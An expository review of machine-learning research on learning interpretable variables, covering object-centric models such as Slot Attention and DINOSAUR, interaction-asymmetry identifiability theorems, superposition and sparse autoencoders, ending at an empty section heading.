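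A variable that meets the theorems' standard may still not suit every purpose. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) treats learned variables as measuring instruments with an unknown scale. Suppose a treatment leaves half of a group of plants at height 0 and half at height 4, while all untreated plants reach 2.5. The treatment lowers the average height from 2.5 to 2. But if the learned variable is the square of the height, which the theorems permit, its average rises from 6.25 to 8, and the treatment seems to help. Such a variable can still be used to correct for a confounder, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome, because the correction only requires the variable to preserve all the information about the confounder.

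Yao and colleagues also propose a score that, unlike MCC, is not inflated by correlations between the true factors. It tests whether a learned variable still depends on a true factor once all the other true factors are known, and counts the results that contradict the theory. Computing the score still requires the true factors.

### What people still have to know

These methods don't need labels for individual images, but people still need to know something about the variables. To collect share pairs for size, someone has to think of size as a factor and recognise when two images match in size. This can be much easier than labelling. Shu and colleagues point out that it is easier to find pictures of different people wearing the same glasses than to define a set of labels for styles of glasses. However, full disentanglement requires such pairs for every factor, so people also need a list of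 the factors.

Methods that use interventions can have a similar requirement that is easy to miss. Several theorems assume only that the learner knows which interventions share a target. Ng and colleagues prove that, for interventions on single variables, this is equivalent to knowing the targets, apart from the order of the variables. In the light tunnel, the engineers who could turn up the red light on its own already knew that red light was a variable. They stood to gain an encoder that could read it from an image. The gain is larger in biology, where a researcher may know which gene an experiment silenced without knowing which hidden process in the cell responds.

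Video and naturally varying environments take the least human effort, because nobody has to choose what changes. Someone must still judge whether the generator stays the same throughout. If two hospitals use different scanners, a method that compares their data may treat a difference between the scanners as a difference between the patients. The data also limit which variables a method can separate. If the cube and its shadow move together in every frame, their positions may end up as one variable, and a person, or an agent that can move the lamp, must collect the frames that would separate them.

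## Can assumptions about how parts interact take the place of supervision?

Learning from pairs, videos or interventions requires specially collected data. Another approach uses ordinary single images and gets the missing information from an assumption about the generator. Simon and colleagues, for example, assume that factors change the image in orthogonal directions. A broader family of assumptions holds that variables of the same object jointly affect the image in more complicated ways than variables of different objects do. Nobody has to label objects or identify when they change, but the assumption has to be true of the scenes.

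### Parts of one concept and parts of two

People see an apple and a dog as two things, but the front and back halves of a car as parts of one thing. *Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) explains this difference with the principle that interactions within a concept are more complex than interactions between concepts. A car can move while the buildings around it stay as they are, but if only its front half moves, it is no longer a car. Different things sometimes interact too, as when a cube reflects the cylinder next to it, but the reflection doesn't change the cube's structure.

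They formalize this by treating each concept as a slot and measuring complexity with derivatives of the generator $f$. In the table, $f_l$ is the value of pixel $l$, and $z_i$ and $z_j$ are variables from different slots.

| Interaction between slots | Condition on every pixel | Scene |
|---|---|---|
| None (order 0) | $\frac{\partial f_l}{\partial z_i}\,\frac{\partial f_l}{\partial z_j} = 0$ | A cube and a sphere that stand apart |
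| At most first order | $\frac{\partial^2 f_l}{\partial z_i\,\partial z_j} = 0$ | Two spotlights whose beams overlap on a wall |
| At most second order | Every third derivative that involves both $z_i$ and $z_j$ is zero | A polished surface that reflects a lamp |

When the cube and the sphere stand apart, no pixel depends on both. This is stricter than orthogonality, which only requires the products in the first row to add up to zero over the whole image. Where two beams overlap, their light adds, so turning up one beam makes a pixel brighter without changing how much light the other contributes. With the reflection, a pixel's value is roughly $rc$, where $r$ is how polished the surface is and $c$ is the brightness of the lamp. The lamp affects the pixel more when the surface is more polished, so the second derivative with respect to $r$ and $c$ is 1, instead of 0 as with the beams, but all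 the third derivatives are zero.

The full assumption is that, for some number $n$, any two slots have at most $n$th-order interactions, and no slot can be split into two parts whose interactions are that simple. The second condition must hold for every choice of coordinates inside a slot. For example, we could describe an object's position by $x$ and $y$ or by $x+y$ and $x-y$, and whether the condition holds should not depend on which description we choose.

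### A pixel that exposes the rotation

Suppose two concepts have one variable each, $a$ and $b$, and one pixel of an image equals $e^a + e^b$. The pixel's derivative with respect to $a$ is $e^a$, which does not depend on $b$, so the mixed second derivative is zero and the interaction is at most first order.

Now describe the same images with the rotated variables $u = (a-b)/\sqrt2$ and $v = (a+b)/\sqrt2$. The pixel becomes

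$$e^{(u+v)/\sqrt2} + e^{(v-u)/\sqrt2},$$

and differentiating with respect to $u$ and then $v$ gives

$$\frac{\partial^2 f_l}{\partial u\,\partial v} = \frac{e^a - e^b}{2}.$$

At $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ this is 0.86, but it must be zero everywhere in a model that allows only first-order interactions between slots, so such a model cannot use $u$ and $v$. This holds even if $a$ and $b$ are independent Gaussian variables, whose distribution does not reveal the rotation.

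For any generator without second-order interactions between $a$ and $b$, the same calculation gives

$$\frac{\partial^2 f_l}{\partial u\,\partial v} = \frac12\left(\frac{\partial^2 f_l}{\partial a^2} - \frac{\partial^2 f_l}{\partial b^2}\right).$$

This formula also shows when the rule fails. If a pixel equals $a + b$, both terms on the right are zero, so the rule can't exclude the rotation when the generator is linear. If a pixel equals $a^2 + b^2$, both terms are 2 and cancel. The rule fails to exclude the rotation for a whole image only if, at every pixel, the two terms are both zero or cancel.

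The second half of the asymmetry rules out the linear generator. When $n = 1$ and a slot has a single variable, this half requires the second derivative with respect to that variable to be non-zero in at least one pixel, but a linear generator's second derivatives are all zero. To rule out the cancellation, Brady and colleagues add a condition called sufficient independence. Roughly, the patterns of pixel changes that belong to one slot must not be combinations of those that belong to the others. This requires enough pixel values. Two one-variable concepts need at least four in the first-order case. A cube and a sphere, with five variables each, together need at least 40, or 135 if second-order interactions are allowed. A 64 by 64 color image has 12,288, which is more than enough.

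### What the theorems prove

The first theorem covers $n = 0$, 1 and 2, and Brady and colleagues conjecture that it holds for larger $n$. It assumes that the generator is smooth and reversible, that it satisfies both halves of the asymmetry and sufficient independence, and that the combinations of latent values in the data form a suitably connected region. Under these assumptions, if a model is smooth and reversible on the data, has slots of the right sizes, and has at most $n$th-order interactions between slots, then each slot contains exactly one true concept, up to reordering the slots and a reversible change inside each. The concepts may be statistically dependent, and the theorem requires no labels, pairs or interventions.

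The proof works by contradiction. Suppose a model puts half of the cube's variables in one slot and half in another. Those halves interact in a complex way, because the cube can't be split into simply interacting parts. To draw the cube correctly, the decoder would need an equally complex interaction between those two slots, which the rule forbids.

The second theorem concerns new combinations. Brady and colleagues show that a generator with at most $n$th-order interactions between $K$ slots must have the form

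$$f(z) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} f^k(z_{B_k}) + \sum_{|\alpha| \le n} c_\alpha z^\alpha,$$

where $z_{B_k}$ is the content of slot $k$. Each $f^k$ can be as complicated as necessary but depends on a single slot. The second sum is a polynomial of degree at most $n$, and only there can variables from different slots multiply one another. A polynomial that is known on a small region is known everywhere. So if a model has separated the concepts in the combinations it has seen, and the limit on interactions holds everywhere, its decoder is also right for combinations it has not seen.

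Two earlier results are special cases. *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) assumes that each pixel depends on at most one object at a time and that the parts of an object share information, which is equivalent to the asymmetry with $n = 0$. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) studies decoders that produce a separate image of each object and add the images together, which is the case $n = 1$.

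Lachapelle and colleagues tested additive decoders on images of two coloured balls. In one data set the balls moved only up and down, and the training images never showed both in the upper half. In another, they moved in two dimensions. The table gives scores out of 100 for how well each learned block matches one ball, averaged over ten runs.

| Images | Additive decoder | Ordinary decoder |
|---|---|---|
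| Up and down, familiar combinations | 91.5 | 70.6 |
| Up and down, both balls high | 89.5 | 73.7 |
| Two dimensions, independent positions | 92.2 | 53.9 |
| Two dimensions, dependent positions | 99.9 | 78.1 |

Both kinds of decoder reconstructed the training images almost perfectly, so the difference comes from the restriction. The ordinary decoder scored 70.6, close to the 71 expected if two independent variables were completely mixed. The additive decoder could also draw images with both balls high, a combination it had never seen.

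The test favoured the theory, because Lachapelle and colleagues removed every two-dimensional image in which one ball hid part of the other. An additive decoder cannot represent this overlap, because it adds together a separate picture of each ball, and one ball's picture can't depend on where the other ball is. Some scenes that look unsuitable for an additive decoder can be made suitable by rescaling the pixel values. For instance, when a lamp's brightness multiplies a surface's colour, taking the logarithm of each pixel turns the product into a sum.

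Allowing second-order interactions still leaves out occlusion and many reflections. It adds products of two variables from different slots, such as $rc$, but no such product can switch an object's effect on and off, as occlusion does. Many reflections are too complex because they have non-zero third derivatives. If the cube moves, for example, its red patch moves across the sphere, so the value of one pixel is the sphere's polish multiplied by a function of the cube's position that rises and falls. The theorems therefore go beyond additive scenes but do not yet cover ordinary photographs.

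A working system also needs an encoder that can read new combinations, not only a decoder that can draw them. The encoder learns from images of the training combinations alone, and Brady and colleagues point out that it may return arbitrary values for others. Earlier researchers had trained the encoder on new combinations drawn by the decoder, but this did not work with more than two objects. Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) later argued in *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* that the restrictions that would make an encoder generalise to new combinations are much more complex than those for a decoder, and generally infeasible to build in.

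### Slots that compete

Researchers were separating objects without labels before they had a theory of why it worked. The most influential method is Slot Attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues built into an autoencoder in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (2020).

1. A network turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, each describing a small region and its location.
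2. The model creates $K$ slots, each a random vector drawn from the same learned bell curve.
3. For every region $i$ and slot $j$, the model computes a score $M_{i,j}$ for how well they match. It converts the scores into shares, $e^{M_{i,j}} / \sum_l e^{M_{i,l}}$, which add up to one over the slots.
4. Each slot takes an average of the features, weighted by its shares, and a small recurrent network uses this average to update the slot.
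5. The model repeats steps 3 and 4, three times in training.
6. The decoder turns each slot into a picture and a mask that marks where the picture applies. At every pixel the masks add up to one, and the weighted sum of the pictures is the reconstruction.

Training minimises the squared difference between the reconstruction and the original image. The slots compete in step 3. If a region on the cube scores 2 with one slot and 0 with another, their shares are 0.88 and 0.12. The first slot then moves closer to the cube's features, and its share grows in the next round. All slots use the same weights, so any slot can hold any object, and the random start determines which one does.

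This decoder resembles an additive one because each slot is decoded into its own image. Lachapelle and colleagues offer their theorem as a partial explanation of why such models find objects, but they stress that the decoder is not exactly additive. The masks sum to one at every pixel, so changing one slot's mask also changes how much the other slots contribute.

Object discovery is the task of grouping an image's pixels into objects. It is usually scored with the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which compares the model's grouping with the true one and is 0 on average for a random grouping and 100 for a perfect one. Locatello and colleagues left out the background, a variant often called FG-ARI. Slot Attention scored 98.8 on CLEVR6, the CLEVR scenes with at most six solids, 91.3 on a data set of coloured two-dimensional shapes, and 99.5 on simple block figures. The 99.5 is an average that leaves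 out one run of five, in which the model cut the images into stripes. With a plain network in place of steps 2 to 5, the model scored only 60.4 on CLEVR6.

The model partly relied on colour. It scored 69.4 when the two-dimensional shapes were all white on black. Removing colour from CLEVR6 made almost no difference, presumably because shading still distinguishes the solids. Locatello and colleagues expected the method to struggle with complicated textures and backgrounds, and later work confirmed that it does.

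### Penalties in place of a special design

Slot Attention builds competition into the network. Brady and colleagues tested whether a general-purpose Transformer would separate objects if training merely discouraged the wrong solutions. Their theory requires a reversible model with no spare latent variables and little interaction between slots. Enforcing this exactly is too expensive for images, so they approximate it with two penalties:

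$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{rec} + \alpha\, \mathcal L_{interact} + \beta\, \mathcal L_{KL}.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The last is the VAE's Kullback–Leibler term, which discourages the model from using more latent variables than necessary. The middle term is a penalty on the decoder's attention weights. To draw pixel $l$, the decoder gives each slot $k$ a weight $A_{l,k}$, and the weights for a pixel add up to one. The penalty sums the products $A_{l,j}A_{l,k}$ over every pair of slots. Two slots with weights of 0.5 each incur a penalty of 0.25, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 incur 0.09, and a weight of 1 on a single slot incurs none. A slot with zero weight for a pixel has no effect on that pixel.

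Brady and colleagues compared versions of their model against Slot Attention on Sprites, whose images contain two to four flat shapes on a black background, and on CLEVR6. In each pair of scores in the table, the first is the ARI, computed after assigning each pixel to the slot that affects it most. The second is the largest share of influence that any one slot has on a pixel, averaged over pixels, and it is 100 if only one slot affects each pixel. All scores are averages over three runs.

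| Encoder | Decoder | Penalties | Sprites | CLEVR6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention | Separate picture per slot | None | 89.2 / 91.4 | 97.0 / 95.3 |
| Slot Attention | Transformer | None | 90.1 / 73.6 | 95.4 / 63.1 |
| Transformer | Transformer | None | 80.5 / 57.0 | 92.7 / 54.8 |
| Transformer | Transformer | Interaction only | 82.8 / 73.8 | 79.2 / 51.6 |
| Transformer | Transformer | Capacity only | 92.6 / 92.8 | 96.6 / 80.3 |
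| Transformer | Transformer | Both | 93.6 / 95.0 | 96.5 / 83.8 |

With both penalties, the Transformer did better than Slot Attention on Sprites and about as well at grouping pixels on CLEVR6. Slot Attention with separate pictures has the highest second score on CLEVR6, but this is not purely an advantage, because the solids reflect one another and some pixels should therefore depend on two slots. Its decoder failed to draw these reflections, while the Transformer with both penalties drew them.

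These results support the theory less directly than they appear to. The capacity penalty alone accounts for most of the improvement, and the interaction penalty alone worsened performance on CLEVR6. Brady and colleagues found that the capacity penalty can reduce interaction as a side effect, which would reconcile the results with the theory. But a VAE's loss favours orthogonal directions anyway, as Simon and colleagues had shown, and objects that occupy different pixels have orthogonal directions. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the success is due to the asymmetry.

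A model could still fail by putting every object into one large slot, which would satisfy the capacity penalty, although this did not happen in the experiments. The interaction penalty directly targets first-order interactions, but its effect on more complex ones is unclear.

### From toy scenes to photographs

The original Slot Attention fails on photographs, dividing them into patterns that have little to do with objects. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (Seitzer et al., 2022) attributes this to the training task. A model can quickly reduce its pixel error by getting the average colours right, but colour is a poor guide to objects outside simple scenes. A red bus has windows, lights and a number plate that differ in colour from its body, while a red car next to it may match most of the bus.

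Their model, DINOSAUR, keeps the slots and changes what they have to reconstruct. A network called DINO, trained beforehand on the ImageNet photographs without their labels, converts the image into a feature vector for each patch. These features tend to be similar across an object even where its colours differ. The slots have to reproduce the features, so training minimises

$$\mathcal L_{rec} = \lVert y - h \rVert^2,$$

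where $h$ contains the DINO features and $y$ is what the decoder makes of the slots.

The reconstruction target mattered more than the encoder. Slots trained to reconstruct pixels still produced stripes, even when they received DINO features as input. An encoder trained from scratch worked about as well as a pretrained one when the target was DINO features. Three other ways of pretraining without labels gave FG-ARI scores between 37.7 and 40.7 on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, close to DINO's 40.9. So the assumption that separates the objects comes largely from the pretrained features, and people chose the photographs used to learn those features.

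Mean best overlap (mBO) is a stricter measure than FG-ARI. It pairs each true object with the predicted mask that fits it best, divides the area they share by the area they cover together, and averages the results. DINOSAUR scored 31.6 out of 100 on COCO, which was far from solving the task, but Seitzer and colleagues described it as the first fully unsupervised model of its kind to find objects in unrestricted photographs.

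### Object discovery in 2025 and 2026

Later models have improved steadily on this. *Improved Object-Centric Diffusion Learning with Registers and Contrastive Alignment* (2026) introduced CODA, which raised FG-ARI on COCO by 6.1 points over the best earlier model in its comparison. CODA also raised the best score from 52.0 to 59.2 on MOVi-C, which has computer-generated scenes of three to ten scanned objects, and from 56.5 to 59.0 on MOVi-E, which has 11 to 23 objects. Later in the year, *Slot-RAE* (2026) still listed CODA and another model, GLASS, as stronger at object discovery than the older models it used for comparison.

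These models are hard to judge in absolute terms because the measures can disagree. *Does Attention-Guided Masking Really Help Object Discovery in Object-Centric Learning?* (2026) tested one change to how parts of the input are masked during training. On COCO, the change raised ARI for the whole image by 14.8 points but lowered FG-ARI by 2.3, so whether it looks like an improvement depends on which measure is reported.

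Finding an object's outline is also different from representing the object well. In *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026) connected slot models to language models, which then answered questions about photographs. The language model received each image only as seven slot vectors. For comparison, they gave it either 196 vectors from DINOv2, a successor of DINO, or random noise in place of the image. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two question sets with the language model Qwen2-7B.

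| What the language model receives | GQA | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 40.3 | 45.8 |
| DINOSAUR, 7 slots | 53.6 | 62.0 |
| Best slot model, 7 slots | 58.3 | 69.9 |
| DINOv2, 196 vectors | 61.8 | 74.9 |

Singh and colleagues built the best slot model by having the slots reconstruct pixels, DINOv2 features and edge patterns together. With only seven vectors, it keeps more than 80% of the advantage that DINOv2 has over noise. But a correct answer does not prove that the slots are well separated, since the language model may find the colour of the cube in the slot for the sphere. Singh and colleagues therefore propose a score that weights each correct answer by how well the slots that most influenced it cover the right objects.

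### What counts as one object?

Whether a bicycle counts as one object or dozens depends on whether someone wants to park it or repair it. Seitzer and colleagues encountered this ambiguity with DINOSAUR, which sometimes put several related objects into one slot and sometimes split an object into parts. The choice of decoder affected which kind of grouping it tended to produce, and the number of slots affected how finely it divided the scene.

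People usually choose the number of slots by hand. Locatello and colleagues knew how many objects to expect and allowed one more slot than that. They used seven slots for scenes with up to six objects, six for scenes with up to five, and four for scenes with three. An expected object count is much less information than labels, but it is still human input. Seitzer and colleagues also used seven slots on COCO, where many photographs contain dozens of objects, and they acknowledge that a fixed number is often unsuitable.

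One partial remedy is to add slots after training, which Slot Attention allows because its slots all start from the same distribution. Locatello and colleagues trained a model with seven slots, and it still separated objects well when they gave it eleven slots and scenes with up to ten objects. When there were more slots than objects, the model learned to leave the extra ones empty. Another partial remedy, *QASA* (2026), adapts the number of slots using a measure of quality.

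Interaction asymmetry seems to offer a more principled answer, because it defines a concept as something that cannot be split into simply interacting parts, but what counts as simple depends on $n$. If the two spotlights' beams overlap on a wall, and the variables within each beam interact in more complex ways than the beams do with each other, the beams have to share a slot when $n = 0$, because they affect the same pixels, but belong in separate slots when $n = 1$, because their light merely adds. Brady and colleagues say that $n$ is generally unknown, so someone still has to decide how much two things can interact and still count as two. Lachapelle and colleagues describe a related trade-off, in which dividing the variables into smaller blocks gives a stronger guarantee but allows fewer kinds of scene.

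Another response is to accept that the purpose matters and include it in training. *STORM* (2026) trains slots that depend on the task, for robots that handle objects. This is sensible for a robot with a known job, but it abandons the goal of determining the objects from images alone.

The principle may not suit every kind of concept either. Brady and colleagues mention an object's horizontal position, which is a single variable with a fairly simple effect on the image. The asymmetry requires this effect to be more complex than the interactions between position and other variables, and it may not be. It is also unclear how to apply the principle to an idea such as democracy, which has no direct counterpart in pixels or sound. Their experiments cover only objects, so the claim that the principle is general depends on the theory.

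### Masks drawn by people

A more practical objection is that supervised models already find objects better. Segmentation models learn to outline objects from many example masks that people drew or helped to produce. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) compared slot models with two segmentation models, neither of which had trained on the test data sets.

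| Model | Images with masks used in training | MOVi-C, FG-ARI / mBO | MOVi-E, FG-ARI / mBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOSAUR | None | 67.0 / 34.5 | 71.1 / 24.2 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | None | 73.3 / 44.2 | 71.1 / 29.9 |
| HQES | 151,000 | 79.3 / 65.4 | 87.2 / 63.8 |
| SAM | 11 million | 79.7 / 73.5 | 84.7 / 69.7 |

The supervised models score higher on every measure, even though FT-DINOSAUR had additional training on images from the test data sets. Their lead is largest in mBO. The coarse masks of slot models, which assign patches rather than single pixels, may account for part of this, but the lead of up to 16 points in FG-ARI on crowded scenes is harder to explain that way. CODA's FG-ARI of 59 on the same data sets is lower than DINOSAUR's scores here, so the two papers evidently tested under different conditions. Neither paper provides evidence that slot models have since caught up.

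Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the field has largely achieved its original goal of separating objects and should now study what separated objects are useful for. In their test, they cut each object out of a photograph, placed it on a grey background and classified it with CLIP. They did this to keep the background from misleading the classifier, as it can when a water bird is photographed on land. On the hardest group of bird images, accuracy rose from 83.6% for the whole photograph to 92.1% with masks from FT-DINOSAUR and 96.0% with masks from HQES.

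Those gains depend on information that would not be available in practice, because Rubinstein and colleagues used the correct answer to decide which of the many masks showed the bird. When they instead chose the mask by how certain a group of classifiers was, accuracy was 83.8% with FT-DINOSAUR and 86.8% with HQES. On another data set, this method gave worse results than using the whole photograph. They acknowledge this limitation and regard choosing the relevant object as the main unsolved problem. The experiment supports their claim that HQES makes better masks, but it also suggests that finding all the objects is less useful when nothing indicates which one matters.

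One objection to this comparison is that a model trained on 151,000 images with masks does not meet the aim of learning objects with as little human input as possible, however well it performs. Rubinstein and colleagues respond that there is no good reason to insist on this aim. They argue that infants can use motion and depth as well as still images, and that researchers should use whatever data they have. Brady and colleagues point out that many animals separate and recombine concepts without language or masks, which suggests that some unsupervised mechanism exists and that machine learning still lacks it. This is a fair argument for continuing to look for the mechanism, but it does not show that the mechanism resembles interaction asymmetry or works on single images.

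The practical case for supervised segmentation seems strong for everyday photographs, because people have already drawn the masks and anyone can reuse the models trained on them. Unsupervised methods have more to offer when nobody knows what to outline, or when the parts are something other than image regions, such as events in a recording, but researchers have tested them least in those cases.

Neither approach is enough to produce variables that a person can read. The theorems about interaction show only that whole slots can be identified, so a slot that perfectly separates a cube from other objects may still mix the cube's colour with its size. Segmentation models have the same limitation. SAM2, a newer version of SAM, summarises each object it outlines in a vector of 256 numbers. Pistos and Papież (2026), in *Beyond the Encoder*, fine-tuned it to outline tumours in medical scans and found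 that these vectors also carried information about the type of cancer and the chance of recurrence, although the outlining task required neither. Because the 256 numbers are unlabelled, Pistos and Papież had to compute standard measurements of each tumour's shape, intensity and texture separately and compare them with the vectors to find that the two were associated.

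## Do large networks form interpretable variables without being asked to?

Pistos and Papież trained SAM2 only to outline tumours, yet its vectors also carried information about the type of cancer. Many researchers hope that networks trained to predict all of their data also learn variables they weren't asked for, on a much larger scale. Suppose a language model is predicting the next word in a story where somebody pushes a red cube behind a blue sphere. It will do better if it keeps track of each object's position and colour. Nobody tells the model about these variables, but representing them improves its predictions, so perhaps people only need to find the variables that are already there.

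This argument gives a good reason to expect the information to be present, but less reason to expect separate variables, because a network can also compute everything it needs from mixtures of position and colour. Separate variables might still form because each layer of a network takes its input from the previous one mostly through weighted sums. If many different predictions depend on colour, it helps to store colour so that a single weighted sum can extract it.

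### Concepts as directions

While a network processes a word or an image, each layer holds a list of $n$ numbers, its activations, which we can treat as a point in $n$-dimensional space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept corresponds to a direction in this space, and the list of activations is a sum:

$$a = \sum_i c_i v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$ and $c_i$ is how strongly the concept is present. Combining concepts means adding their directions, and a stronger concept means a longer step in the same direction. If we already have labels for a concept such as "red", we can estimate its direction by averaging the activations over red objects and subtracting the average over everything else.

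An update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes, distinguishes two senses in which researchers use "linear". The first is that each feature has only one dimension, and the second is that features follow the rules of addition and scaling. Hue could be linear in only the second sense, because it runs in a circle and so needs a plane instead of a line, but it could still combine with a shape by addition. The update describes the second sense as much more important, because most existing methods would still work if some features had several dimensions, but not if features didn't combine by addition.

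People may not understand the features in either sense. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that a network's activations could be an exact sum of basic directions, many of which match no human concept.

### Three features in two dimensions

The simplest place to look for concepts is in single neurons. Each neuron supplies one number in the list, so it corresponds to one axis of the space. But many neurons appear to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A well-known example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

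The standard explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three features of a text: whether it is in French, whether it is about chess and whether it is about cooking. Only two directions in a plane can be at right angles, but three can be spread 120 degrees apart:

$$v_{\text{French}} = (0, 1), \quad v_{\text{chess}} = (-0.87, -0.5), \quad v_{\text{cooking}} = (0.87, -0.5).$$

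To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the activations by the feature's direction, entry by entry, and adds up the products.

| Features present | Activations | French reading | Chess reading | Cooking reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (0, 1) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| French and chess | (−0.87, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the network replaces negative readings with zero, it reads a single feature perfectly. When two features are present, each reading drops to half its proper strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out. The arrangement therefore works only if the features seldom occur together. It also makes the neurons hard to interpret. The second neuron has the value 1 for French and −0.5 for both chess and cooking, although the three are unrelated.

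Small networks do learn such arrangements. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained networks to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were rare enough, the networks placed them at the corners of a pentagon. By the end of 2026, researchers were again disputing whether large networks also rely on superposition.

### Sparse autoencoders

If the features are in superposition, we have to find their directions without knowing what they are. A sparse autoencoder does this by training a second, simpler network on the activations $a$ of the first. It has far more variables than $a$ has entries, and it computes

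$$h = \max(0,\, W a + b), \qquad \hat a = b' + \sum_{i=1}^{m} h_i d_i.$$

The first formula is the encoder, which gives each of the $m$ features a strength $h_i$ of zero or more. The second is the decoder, which rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' directions $d_i$. Together, these directions are called the dictionary. Training minimises

$$\lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i h_i,$$

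with every $d_i$ kept at length one, so that the network cannot avoid the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most strengths to zero. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest strengths for each input.

A sparse autoencoder's code may be dozens of times longer than its input, whereas an ordinary autoencoder's code is short. Only a few entries are active at once, and researchers hope that each entry will correspond to one concept.

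Naming the features is the last step. Researchers collect the passages of text that activate a feature most strongly, and a person or a language model writes a short description of what the passages have in common. To test the description, another model uses it to predict the feature's activations on new text. The description is good if the predictions are close to the real activations.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) applied the method to a language model with one layer of 512 neurons. The paper argued that the neurons were not natural units for human understanding, and it extracted several thousand features to use instead. These included features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A rater also scored the neurons for interpretability on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron scored 0 because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about what it did.

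Later work on larger models was less encouraging. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes features that had seemed crisp but turned out to be vague. A feature researchers had named "God" could respond to any text that was vaguely religious or awe-inspiring, and sometimes to text with no visible connection to religion. Good average scores for feature descriptions are also weak evidence, because the usual scores often fail to distinguish a trained network from one with random weights. A random network may pass on some of the structure already present in the text.

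### Different runs, different dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders have not settled which variables a network forms, because the features they find depend partly on the random seed. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations and changed only the seed. In two runs on the language model Llama 3 8B, each with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, only 30% of the features appeared in both. The instability also occurred in other models and layers. Autoencoders with the penalty $\lambda \sum_i h_i$ were more stable than TopK ones.

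The remaining 70% may still be meaningful. If a network has millions of real features and each run finds a different selection of them, two runs will overlap only partly. Leask and colleagues (2025) found evidence that this is part of the explanation. Some features from a larger dictionary improved the reconstruction when added to a smaller one, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

As a sparse autoencoder's dictionary grows, its features tend to split into narrower ones. Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions in such a dictionary and showed that many of the narrow features are combinations. The second autoencoder broke down a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Enlarging the dictionary had therefore produced composites rather than the basic units researchers had hoped to find.

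The training loss itself can cause this. Suppose every image shows one object, and a network represents red, blue, cube and sphere by four unit vectors at right angles to each other.

| Dictionary | Active features for a red sphere | Strengths | Penalty $\sum_i h_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, blue, cube, sphere | Red and sphere | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Red cube, red sphere, blue cube, blue sphere | Red sphere | 1.41 | 1.41 |

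Both dictionaries have four features and reconstruct every image's activations perfectly. But the second, which has no variable for colour or shape, has a lower loss because one diagonal vector reaches the same point with less total activation than two perpendicular ones. Sparsity favours a separate feature for every common combination, while a compositional representation would build the combination from reusable parts.

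### What would make the features unique?

Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, treat this as a problem of identifiability, with the network's activations replacing the images in the earlier theorems. A model in their framework consists of a distribution $Q$, which determines how often each combination of concepts occurs, and a rule $K$, which determines the activations each combination produces. Only the resulting distribution of activations is observable, and different pairs of $Q$ and $K$ can produce the same distribution.

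They give a small example in which the activations have two possible states, $u$ and $v$, that occur equally often. In one model, each state has its own concept, and each concept occurs half the time. In a rival model, concept $a$ occurs three quarters of the time and produces $u$ with probability $\frac23$ and $v$ with probability $\frac13$, while concept $b$ occurs a quarter of the time and always produces $v$. The rival also gives $u$ and $v$ equal probability, since $\frac34 \times \frac23 = \frac12$, so no amount of data on the activations can decide between the two models. But they differ on which concept is present when the state is $v$. In the first model it is certain, and in the second $a$ and $b$ are equally likely.

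The ambiguity matters as soon as someone wants to change a network's behaviour. To "turn down" a concept, one converts the activations into concepts with the extractor $h$, makes the change $f_c$, and converts the result back:

$$f_z = h^{-1} \circ f_c \circ h.$$

As Squires and Ravikumar point out, two runs that arrive at different extractors will turn the same instruction into different changes to the network.

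Their main theorem shows which rival models our assumptions fail to rule out. A rival model converts the true concepts into other ones, and such a conversion can go undetected only if our assumptions about $Q$ and our assumptions about $K$ both permit it. In linear ICA, for example, assuming that activations are weighted sums of the concepts permits every reversible linear conversion, and assuming independent Gaussian concepts with equal variance permits rotations, so a rotation goes undetected. Assuming that the concepts are not Gaussian rules out rotations. Squires and Ravikumar use the theorem to recover this result and others, including results for dictionary learning, the older field to which sparse autoencoders belong.

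For dictionary learning, the usual assumptions are roughly these:

1. At most $k$ concepts are active at a time.
2. No two different choices of up to $k$ concepts can produce the same activations.
3. The data contain enough of the possible combinations, with strengths that vary independently.

The dictionary of coloured shapes shows why the third is needed. In that example, red and sphere always had strength 1. If one image could be strongly red but only roughly spherical, and another weakly red but clearly spherical, the single direction for "red sphere" would fit neither, and those four features could no longer reconstruct the activations. The dictionary also has to be the right size. With enough spare entries, an autoencoder could add a separate direction for each of these combinations, which would lower the penalty.

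These conditions are hard to verify because nobody knows how many concepts a language model has, or whether their strengths vary in the required way. Meeting them would also remove only part of the instability. Squires and Ravikumar study what a method could learn if it had unlimited data and found a perfect solution. Real training runs may disagree because several perfect solutions exist, which better assumptions would address, or because each run stops at a different imperfect solution, which calls for better training.

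### The return to single neurons

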